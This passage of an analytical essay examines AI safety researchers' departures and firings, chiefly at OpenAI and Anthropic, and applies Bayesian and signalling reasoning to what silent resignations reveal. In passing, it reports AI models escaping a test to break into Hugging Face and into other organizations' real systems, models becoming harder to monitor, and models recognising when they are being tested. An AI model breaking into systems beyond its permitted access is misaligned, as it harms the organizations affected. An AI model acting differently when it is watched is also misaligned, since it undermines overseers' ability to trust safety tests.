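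Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during that investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on it, and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, meaning that people can check what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

All three researchers had been outspoken in September. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10 percent. A day later, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned against rushing towards AI that improves itself.

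On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They were accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said only that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

A week later the three published a four-page letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied acting outside their jobs, and each posted a separate account on X of what the company had told them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the posts. Put together, the accounts are as follows:

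| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them, and kept his managers informed |
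| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak added that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The three also denied being the source for an article in The Information on 1 September about OpenAI's newest models becoming harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work. They had also heard a rumor about a leaked board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

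OpenAI rejected their account the next day. It said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. An unnamed research leader had already sent staff a memo strongly agreeing with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors inside the company. The leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

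These statements don't fit together perfectly. Saying the violations went "beyond" the work with an evaluator suggests that some of them involved that work, which would match what Korbak says he was told. But this reading depends heavily on one word in NPR's paraphrase.

The three also wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns and to work with outsiders in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They offered no figures and had an obvious interest in making this claim, but it is plausible whichever side is right about the firings. An employee who doesn't know what the three did can't tell what to avoid, so the cautious course is to avoid raising concerns or working with outsiders at all, including conversations with METR that the company wants her to have. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by stating clearly how staff may work with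 outside safety organizations, as the three requested in their letter.

On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. Their letter can't force the company to open its investigation file.

### Retaliation or enforcement?

The dispute is about why OpenAI fired the three, not only whether they broke a rule. Even if they did, the firings would still be retaliation if the company would have overlooked the same violation by someone less troublesome.

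The public evidence is limited and mixed. Many of the company's critics kept their jobs. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing the development of advanced AI, so outspokenness alone can't explain why the company dismissed these three. Tech Times UK found no reporting that connected their public remarks with the dismissals. But at least one of them says the company gave him no written reasons, and the rules on talking to outside investigators were apparently still being developed while he was talking to them. A company might give vague reasons to hide its real motive or because its lawyers had told it to say as little as possible.

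Some records could settle much of this, and Wang's case looks the easiest to settle. A mail server log would show how many of the executive's messages she opened, and IT records would show whether and when she asked to lose her access. If the log shows that she opened one message and reported it to the executive minutes later, the company would need some other basis for its charge of repeated violations. Evidence that she opened dozens over several weeks would disprove her account.

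To investigate the cases of Korbak and Balesni, someone would need the written policy in force on the day of each contact, the messages, and any approval from their managers. Balesni says that board members and top executives knew about his work with other companies, and they could confirm or deny this. METR has its own copies of whatever Korbak sent it, but declined to comment on the firings.

Even then the investigator would have to compare their treatment with that of other employees. Firing a safety researcher for sharing a sensitive file would look like retaliation if OpenAI had previously only warned a sales manager who sent an equally sensitive file to a customer, but like enforcement if it had fired the sales manager too. The date the investigation began also matters. If it began in August, before the public remarks, those remarks are unlikely to have prompted it, although something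 the three had said inside the company still could have.

Under California's main whistleblower statute, an employee first has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. That is a heavy burden, but the statute covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to public bodies or to people at the company with authority over the matter. A conversation with a nonprofit evaluator may well fall outside it, even if it is useful for safety.

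OpenAI holds all the records that would help most, apart from METR's copies. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that the companies still control how much outsiders hear about their safety failures. An independent reviewer with access to the file could reach a finding without publishing secrets. The Safety and Security Committee, to which the three addressed their letter, could ask for such a review.

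### Where protected voice ends

AI developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. If any worried employee could hand model designs or security details to outsiders, competitors and hackers would soon get them, which would itself be a safety problem. The Right to Warn signatories accepted this when they made an exception for trade secrets.

Who receives the information matters at least as much as what it contains. If Ruth shows the test logs to a board member, they stay inside the company. Federal trade-secret law also protects her if she gives a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. If she sends the same logs to a friend at a safety nonprofit, she has probably broken her contract, even if the friend is better qualified than the official to understand them. An evaluator the company has invited in, as OpenAI invited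 METR, falls in between. Ruth may talk to its staff, but perhaps not about everything, and she can know the limits only if someone has written them down.

Confidentiality rules also restrict specific claims more than general warnings. Balesni could say publicly that AI might kill everyone and keep his job for another few weeks, because the remark revealed nothing about OpenAI's systems. Ruth could post that her company rushes its safety tests at fairly small legal risk, at least if she hasn't signed a non-disparagement agreement. But she would have to disclose unpublished test results to say that a time limit cut off forty-one of ninety hacking tasks. An employee who wants to warn the public without breaking her contract will therefore tend to leave out the details that would let others check her claims.

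## How much departing AI staff have said

Most people who have left AI developers over safety have publicly given no reason, or only a general one. A few have named a decision, a system or a date that someone else could check. Their public statements are a poor guide to what they told their employers, because some of those who were most polite in public had argued hard inside the company.

### Silence and polite farewells

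In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement that spring, told Fortune that about thirty people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people can. He estimated that about sixteen remained. He thought the others had been "individually giving up" rather than acting together.

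Kokotajlo had been gone for four months by then, so he probably relied on former colleagues for some of this, and he didn't claim to know everyone's reasons. The total also depends on whom one counts, since he didn't have in mind safety work such as stopping a chatbot from giving rude answers. Most of the people in his estimate said little or nothing publicly about why they left. Those who left before late May 2024 also had to worry about the exit agreement.

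When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024, he called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous", said he was confident it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and mentioned a new project that meant a lot to him. He gave no hint of a complaint. Yet in November 2023 he had voted with the board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, after writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The public learned of the memo only in 2025, from Sutskever's sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman.

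So Sutskever left without much public explanation, but OpenAI's directors had a fifty-two-page memo from him. The memo dealt mainly with Altman's honesty and his treatment of other executives, and it doesn't prove that Sutskever left over safety. Altman returned within days of his removal, and a law firm's review later found that his conduct had not required the board to remove him. The name of Sutskever's next company, Safe Superintelligence, suggests that he cared about safety but doesn't show what he thought OpenAI had got wrong.

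### Warnings about the world

Some departing staff have warned about AI in general without accusing their employer of much. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risks, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Hinton said at the time that Google had "acted very responsibly".

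Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter that he had first shared with his team. According to Gizmodo, he listed his work on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, on why chatbots flatter people, and on one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He was much less specific about his worries, writing that "the world is in peril," and not only from AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society, but he gave no example of Anthropic failing to do so.

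Reporters made fun of the letter. Gizmodo called the threat in it mostly undefined, and PC Gamer noted the four footnotes and the closing poem. The letter was vague, but Sharma may not have been trying to report anything. He was leaving to write and study poetry, and much of the letter explains a change in his life. An outsider would most want to follow up the remark about values, which his team could at least ask him to explain.

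### Criticism that outsiders could partly check

Jan Leike, who with Sutskever ran OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left the same week and was far blunter. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

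Leike's complaint about computing power was the most useful one because readers could check it against a public promise. In July 2023 OpenAI had said it would give the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years. Within days of Leike's resignation, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything like that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike himself gave no figures. OpenAI's leaders had evidently heard the complaint before he made it public.

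Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, was more specific about her objections. In February 2026 she announced in The New York Times that she had resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that a company that depends on advertising has a growing incentive to use this information to influence them. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but worried that the company would weaken those rules to earn more from advertising, as she thought Facebook had. She proposed independent oversight of how the company uses conversations, and other ways to fund free access, such as charging businesses more.

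Hitzig named a decision and a date, but both were public, since anyone who used ChatGPT could see the advertisements. She added an expert's argument about the decision, which she could make without disclosing anything confidential.

Kokotajlo came closest to giving the public a specific claim it could not have got elsewhere. He told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then looked again and confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft could not have checked a vaguer claim that the companies sometimes ignored their own safety procedures.

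He said that while still at the company he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed.

William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that for long periods hundreds of engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models (transcript in Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). An auditor with the old access records could test that claim. Saunders named the weakness only after he had left, and he described it in broad terms, which was probably wise because details could help someone steal a model.

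### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent AI that improves itself.

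*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would behave responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, and urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

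Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September the first of them had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about 1 million.

Coxon was less senior than either man, and his message was close to Leike's. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centers, and in July OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so the number of views is no reason to trust Coxon more than Sharma.

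#### What he had seen

The day after the posts, Coxon narrowed his accusation in an interview with Axios. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He worried about what would happen later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or skip steps in overseeing the models. He also did not think current AI threatened civilization, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

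Coxon's use of "responsibly" seems to reflect his view that a company can follow all its own rules and still act irresponsibly if it is hurrying to build something it doesn't know how to control. Someone who had read only the posts might easily have assumed instead that he had watched Anthropic break a rule. His view is coherent, but no investigator could confirm or refute it by checking Anthropic's files for violations.

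He did describe one problem from his daily work. Models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it, he said, which makes their good behavior in tests less reassuring. Anthropic and other developers had already published evidence of this.

That week, Anthropic published more checkable information about itself, such as dated events involving named systems, than Coxon's posts contained. Its assessment, released on 9 September, covered four incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

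#### His motives

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, so waiting until November might have earned him a great deal. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which counters the common suspicion that AI staff exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to sell them. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI in the same posts.

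Critics looked for other motives and found that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview with him eighteen minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts had shared the post within fifteen minutes. Some alleged that AI safety campaign groups had paid for the effort, though paddo found the evidence thin. Others said he had worked at Anthropic for as little as six weeks, too short a time to judge it.

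The timing suggests that Coxon planned the announcement with at least one newspaper. That doesn't make him insincere, since people who want to be heard usually plan. A better objection is that he stayed only four months, which is enough to learn how colleagues talk about the future, but perhaps not enough to find out how a company behaves when a safety test delays an important release. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but not that he was right.

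It is less clear what Coxon told Anthropic before he left. Reporters wrote at length about his fears but very little about whether he had raised them with a manager. He had not hidden his general view. That summer he had signed an appeal in which more than a thousand AI company employees asked for ways to deliberately slow the technology down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it too, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, so he shared part of Coxon's view.

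#### The replies from Anthropic

Anthropic officially replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. A spokesperson pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework, and said the company wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its releases, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This hardly conflicts with what Coxon had written, since Anthropic could have the best safeguards in the industry while the whole industry moved too fast. He also had not accused the company of a specific breach that it could deny.

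Some of Coxon's former colleagues went much further. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence that was clearly on track. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

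One of Coxon's claims was about his colleagues' beliefs, which they could confirm themselves. Their replies confirmed nothing about misconduct. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate, although it is close to other specialists' estimates. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from advances in AI, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not the remedy. In an essay published the day before the CNN interview, he wrote that pacing AI did not mean stopping training.

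#### What followed

Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. According to the Reuters reporter Rozen, the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and included members who seldom debate AI rules. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says the posts led three senators with opposing views on AI to back the same bill.

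On 5 October Coxon testified at a ten-hour New York City Council hearing. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, were also on the witness list. Coxon said that AI companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", and that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, possibly leading to extinction.

The remark about breaking things sounds harsher than what he had told Axios. He may have been thinking mostly of OpenAI, where he had worked for much longer, or describing a general attitude. Either way, he was still talking about how the companies think, not about a test or a release that went wrong.

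The council was then considering several bills that would make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems used in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines from companies that break the law (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). The last proposal would do little for someone in Coxon's position, because he had not accused anyone of breaking a law. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, also invited other current and former employees to come forward with information, on the record or confidentially (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026). That offer might help an engineer with a specific claim more than publicity would.

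Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of other events. Altman and Elon Musk joined Amodei in saying that AI development needed to slow down, but they did so after a summer in which models from several companies had broken into real systems. President Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax" and signed an agreement in late September under which companies would take voluntary steps. A month after he resigned, Coxon had clearly changed what politicians were talking about, but it was not yet clear whether he had changed any rules.

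### Should he have given details?

Several journalists complained that Coxon had said nothing anyone could act on. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, pointed out that he named no project that someone could shut down, no leader who should resign, and no moment when executives had ignored a warning sign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public.

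Krietzberg's definition is narrower than some, and both Axios and Menin called Coxon a whistleblower. But the complaint holds whether or not that label fits, because a legislator who believed every word of the posts would still not have known which test to require or which decision to investigate.

One reply is that staff have a duty of confidentiality, which restricts details more than general warnings. That duty explains why Coxon posted no screenshots, but it doesn't fully explain the lack of detail, since Kokotajlo described the tests in India without publishing a document. Coxon also said he had no example of Anthropic compromising safety under competitive pressure, so he may have had little to withhold, at least on that subject.

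A better reply is that Coxon was worried about a direction rather than an act. Suppose Ruth's company has run all its hacking tests properly so far but plans to halve the time for testing each new model. She can object to the plan before anyone has run a bad test, and it would be odd to tell her to wait for one. Coxon's fear is similar but on a much larger scale, and if he is right, the proof might come too late to be useful.

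People can still be specific about a direction. Ruth could say how many days the plan allows and which tests won't fit into them. Coxon was a little specific when he asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He could have added what would count as enough understanding, who at Anthropic would decide, and whether anyone had written the condition down. Some of that would have been confidential, but probably not all of it.

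Forlini saw some value in the posts. She gave Coxon credit for giving up his shares, and suggested that a warning without details might make it easier for others to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove everything first. This seems plausible, since many people stay silent because they lack solid data. Hubinger and Marks did speak up within a day or so, although they too wrote about beliefs and plans, not incidents.

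### Who left in protest?

On forums where people discuss AI safety, posters have argued over how many of OpenAI's leavers really left in protest. The answer depends heavily on the rule for counting. Seven well-known departures from 2024 show how much difference it makes:

| Left OpenAI in 2024 | Public criticism of how it handled safety | Reason given for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Lost trust in the company to handle AGI responsibly |
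| Leike | Yes | Disagreement over priorities had reached a breaking point |
| Saunders | Yes | Lost faith that it would make responsible decisions about AGI |
| Gretchen Krueger, policy researcher | Yes, a week after resigning | Said she shared Leike's and Sutskever's concerns |
| Miles Brundage, adviser on preparing for AGI | Mild: no AI company was ready for AGI, including OpenAI | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish |
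| Sutskever | None when he left | A new project |
| John Schulman, co-founder | None | Wanted to concentrate on alignment research, at Anthropic |

Three people, or four if Krueger is included, said they left because they had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety. Counting every prominent person who left after working on safety gives seven. Schulman is the clearest reason not to use the broader count, because he said explicitly that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. But the narrower count leaves out Sutskever, who had tried to remove the chief executive, and anyone who kept quiet for the sake of money or friendships.

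Kokotajlo's larger estimate has the same problem. If 15 percent of OpenAI's technical staff left in an ordinary year (a made-up figure), four or five of his thirty safety researchers would have gone anyway, which leaves nine or ten departures to explain. Protest or better offers could account for those. Anthropic was hiring people with their skills, and both Leike and Schulman went there. Leike's case also shows that a researcher can leave in protest and for another job at the same time, since someone who distrusts his employer has more reason than most to consider a rival's offer.

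Some people stay despite serious concerns. Hubinger thinks that AI may well kill everyone, and he works at Anthropic. A company could lose very few safety researchers even if most of them were deeply worried, or lose many because a competitor had doubled its salaries.

Departures for pay, tiredness or a rival's offer look the same from outside as quiet departures over safety, and the reasons are often mixed. If Ruth loses the argument about the time limit, works seventy-hour weeks until the release and then takes a job elsewhere at twice her salary, she may not be sure herself which of the three made her leave, and her farewell post would thank her colleagues whatever the reason.

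## What is lost when someone leaves without a specific claim

When an employee leaves over a safety problem without describing it, the people who could fix the problem may never learn what it was. The argument for worrying about this has three premises:

- Insiders know things about a developer's models and tests that other people don't.
- From an unexplained departure, other people can infer at most that something may be wrong.
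- To fix a problem, someone has to know what it is, where it is and roughly how bad it is.

If all three premises are true, a quiet departure deprives the company, and perhaps the public, of what they need to act. Ruth's case fits them well. If she resigns without mentioning the time limit, her director might guess that she was unhappy about the release, but he would have no reason to open the log of one hacking test and count the tasks that ran out of time.

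Ruth knows several things, and some are easier to pass on than others. The table covers the case where she leaves and has told nobody else.

| What Ruth knows | If she makes a specific claim | If she gives a general warning | If she leaves silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact: a time limit cut off 41 of 90 tasks | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| The evidence: which logs show it | Survives if she names them | Lost | Lost |
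| The severity: whether the model might be dangerous | Partly survives, as her estimate | Only her alarm survives | Lost |
| Who else knows: a colleague who saw the same logs | Survives only if she adds it | Lost | Lost |
| The remedy: run the test again with more time | Survives, or is easy to work out | Usually too broad to use | Lost |
| Her skill at noticing such faults | Lost | Lost | Lost |

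The logs stay on the company's server whatever Ruth does, but if she leaves silently, the company loses its reason to read them. It loses her skill however she leaves, even if she writes a perfect memo first. Even a specific claim would leave the severity partly uncertain, because Ruth herself doesn't know what the model would have done with more time.

### How much one departure shows

An outsider can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much to infer from a resignation. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 10 percent of companies like Ruth's have a serious safety problem that nobody is fixing, and each company has one engineer in a position to notice such a problem. Each year, 15 percent of these engineers leave if there is no problem, and 25 percent leave if there is one.

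Out of 10,000 such companies, 1,000 have a problem, and 250 of their engineers leave. The other 9,000 companies lose 1,350 engineers. So 250 of the 1,600 departures, or about 16 percent, come from companies with a problem. An outsider who sees one departure should therefore raise the estimated chance that the company has a problem from 10 to about 16 percent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds of a problem are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The outsider multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the problem exists than if it doesn't. For one departure the ratio is 25/15, or 1.67, which gives odds of 0.185 and a probability of 0.185/1.185, again about 16 percent. For three independent departures, the outsider multiplies the starting odds by 1.67 three times. For a specific claim, the outsider multiplies them by 10 if we assume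 that an engineer is ten times more likely to make the claim when the problem is real.

| What the outsider sees | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% |
| One unexplained departure | 1.67 | 16% |
| Three independent departures | 4.63 | 34% |
| One specific claim | 10 | 53% |

Ruth's claim is more useful than the gap between 34 and 53 percent suggests, because it identifies which test to check. Suppose the company ran sixty safety tests before the release and that, if there is a problem, exactly one of them is faulty. After three unexplained departures, each test has about a 0.6 percent chance of being the faulty one, and the board would have to recheck all sixty to find it. After Ruth's claim, the board knows of one test with a 53 percent chance of being faulty, and somebody can count its unfinished tasks in an afternoon.

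### Copied decisions, rival offers and gag clauses

The 34 percent figure assumes that the three people decide independently. If Omar and another colleague resign only because Ruth did, their departures add no evidence, and the estimate stays at 16 percent. In practice the estimate would often fall between the two, since colleagues who had read the logs and thought Ruth was wrong would be less likely to follow her.

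People who leave on principle often coordinate. Clark (2022) wrote that more than a hundred US federal officials resigned on principle during the first Trump administration, many of them in coordination with others. Clark thought coordination was most powerful when senior officials threatened to resign together to deter an abuse. A joint resignation can put heavy pressure on an employer while giving outsiders little more evidence than a single resignation would.

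Offers from rivals also weaken the inference. If a competitor doubles its salaries and both departure rates rise by 20 percentage points, to 35 and 45 percent, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.29. One departure then raises the chance of a problem only to 12.5 percent, and three independent departures raise it to 19 percent. The problem causes as many extra departures as before, but they are harder to distinguish from the others.

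A gag clause, such as a non-disparagement agreement, removes evidence that would help outsiders tell troubled companies from sound ones. Suppose that without one, 50 of the 250 engineers who leave troubled companies make a specific claim, and 45 of the 1,350 who leave sound companies mistakenly do the same. Outsiders can then put the chance of a problem at 53 percent where the engineer made a claim and 13 percent where the engineer left silently. If everyone signs and obeys a gag clause, outsiders see 1,600 silent departures and have to put the chance at 16 percent for all of them. Silence becomes slightly more suspicious, which is unfair to the sound companies.

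### Departures from company boards

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, but financial economists have studied a similar question about independent directors, the board members who don't work for the company. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) looks at what happened at large American companies in the year after a director left. It counts four kinds of bad event: a restatement of earnings because of irregularities, a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, an acquisition that investors received badly, and an extreme fall in the share price. At least one of these happened in 18.8 percent of the study's yearly company records.

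Departures as a whole did not predict bad events. Most directors were leaving for ordinary reasons such as age or a new seat on another board. The researchers then used a statistical model to identify surprise departures, those of directors who had been given a better than 75 percent chance of staying another year. After these departures, the chance of a bad event was a little over three percentage points higher, at roughly 22 percent.

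It is more likely that some directors leave because they see trouble coming than that their leaving causes it. A departure could cause trouble because a board with an empty seat may make worse decisions, so the researchers checked what happened after directors died. A death is a surprise that has nothing to do with what the director expected, and bad events were no more common afterwards.

This supports the premise that others can infer only a little from a bare exit, and suggests that the invented rise from 10 to 16 percent may even be too large. An engineer who has read the logs may know more about a particular fault than a part-time director knows about a company's accounts, which would make her departure more informative. But an outsider would first have to work out whether her departure was surprising, which is hard because AI researchers change companies so often. Investors in the study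 also couldn't tell from the departure which of four quite different kinds of trouble to prepare for.

The law already requires listed American companies to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, found 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. The companies disclosed that four of these were over disagreements.

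Most of the others who left probably had no undisclosed concerns, but some did. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board, the company's filing mentioned no disagreement. Later reports described his frustration with Meta's plans for virtual worlds and said he had raised policy concerns at a board meeting before he left. Dave Morton, Tesla's chief accounting officer, left after less than a month without citing any concern about the company's finances or leadership. Later reports said he felt executives had ignored his worries about taking the company private.

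Eckstein and Granov give several reasons why directors keep quiet, including fear of being seen as troublemakers, fear of lawsuits, and the shares they hold. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*, found evidence that directors hide their motives behind harmless reasons that nobody can check. Investors seemed to suspect this, since they reacted negatively to these resignations, but they underreacted, apparently because the harmless explanation reassured some of them.

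### Leaving at great personal cost

An unexplained exit may be more informative if the person sacrificed a lot to leave. *Should You Resign?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes this point about government lawyers: someone who gives up a lot by resigning probably thinks the issue is important. The argument applies signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. In this theory, an action credibly signals a hidden quality or belief when people without it would have to give up too much to imitate the action.

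Ruth can signal in this way by choosing when to leave. If she leaves in her tenth month, she gives up $400,000 in shares she would have received two months later, and an engineer who only wanted a change would wait. Suppose only 1 percent of engineers leave at that point when there is no problem, and 3 percent when there is one. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so her departure raises the estimated chance of a problem from 10 to 25 percent. An ordinary departure would raise it to 16 percent.

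It is hard to read much into this, for two reasons. A rival may have paid Ruth for the shares she lost, in which case leaving cost her nothing, and outsiders seldom know the terms. And even a truly expensive exit, like Jacob Coxon's, shows only how strongly the person believes something.

A specific claim can also put the person making it at risk. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished between governments making their threats believable by giving something up immediately and doing so by acting in ways that would make backing down later hurt them. Forfeiting shares is the first kind of action. Claiming that a time limit stopped forty-one of ninety tasks is closer to the second, because Ruth will look careless or dishonest if someone counts and finds four. She takes that risk only if she is fairly sure, and her claim also tells people where to look.

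Economic theory also suggests when making it harder to speak up can be useful. *A Simple Model of Voice* (Banerjee and Somanathan, 2001) models a group whose members hold different beliefs and whose leader decides alone. One member may receive evidence and can choose whether to report it. If members can hide evidence but can't invent it, for instance because the leader can check it, making reporting harder always reduces communication. If members can lie, a large group may contain so many potential liars that the leader has to ignore all reports. Making reporting harder can then increase communication, because the remaining reports are more believable.

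Ruth's claim about the forty-one tasks can be checked against the log. Once someone had done that, her losing $400,000 would add almost nothing to its credibility, so any penalty the company attaches to such claims only reduces how many it hears. "The company has stopped taking safety seriously" is much harder to check, so a sacrifice helps listeners tell a serious speaker from one who is merely annoyed. People respect resignations that involve a sacrifice, but that doesn't mean speaking up should generally require one.

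The model also covers what a leader can learn from hearing nothing. Call the initial chance of a problem *p*. Let *a* be the chance that some employee sees evidence of a problem if it exists, *b* the chance that someone sees misleading evidence if it doesn't, and *r* the share of employees who would report what they saw. If no report arrives, the chance of a problem becomes:

*p*(1 − *ra*) / [*p*(1 − *ra*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *rb*)]

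Suppose *p* is 10 percent, *a* is 60 percent and *b* is 6 percent. If everyone would report, a year without reports lowers the chance of a problem from 10 to 4.5 percent. If only one employee in ten would report, the chance falls only to 9.5 percent. So when people with concerns usually leave a company quietly, its managers miss warnings and can no longer take much reassurance from an absence of complaints.

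A bare resignation works well when everyone already has the facts. In 1973 the US attorney general, Elliot Richardson, resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Marginal Revolution uses his case to illustrate common knowledge, because after such a resignation everyone knows that everyone else knows. Richardson didn't need to reveal a hidden fact, since the public knew which order he had refused. Ruth couldn't produce the same effect by resigning over a time limit that nobody had heard of.

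### What colleagues and documents keep, and the Challenger launch

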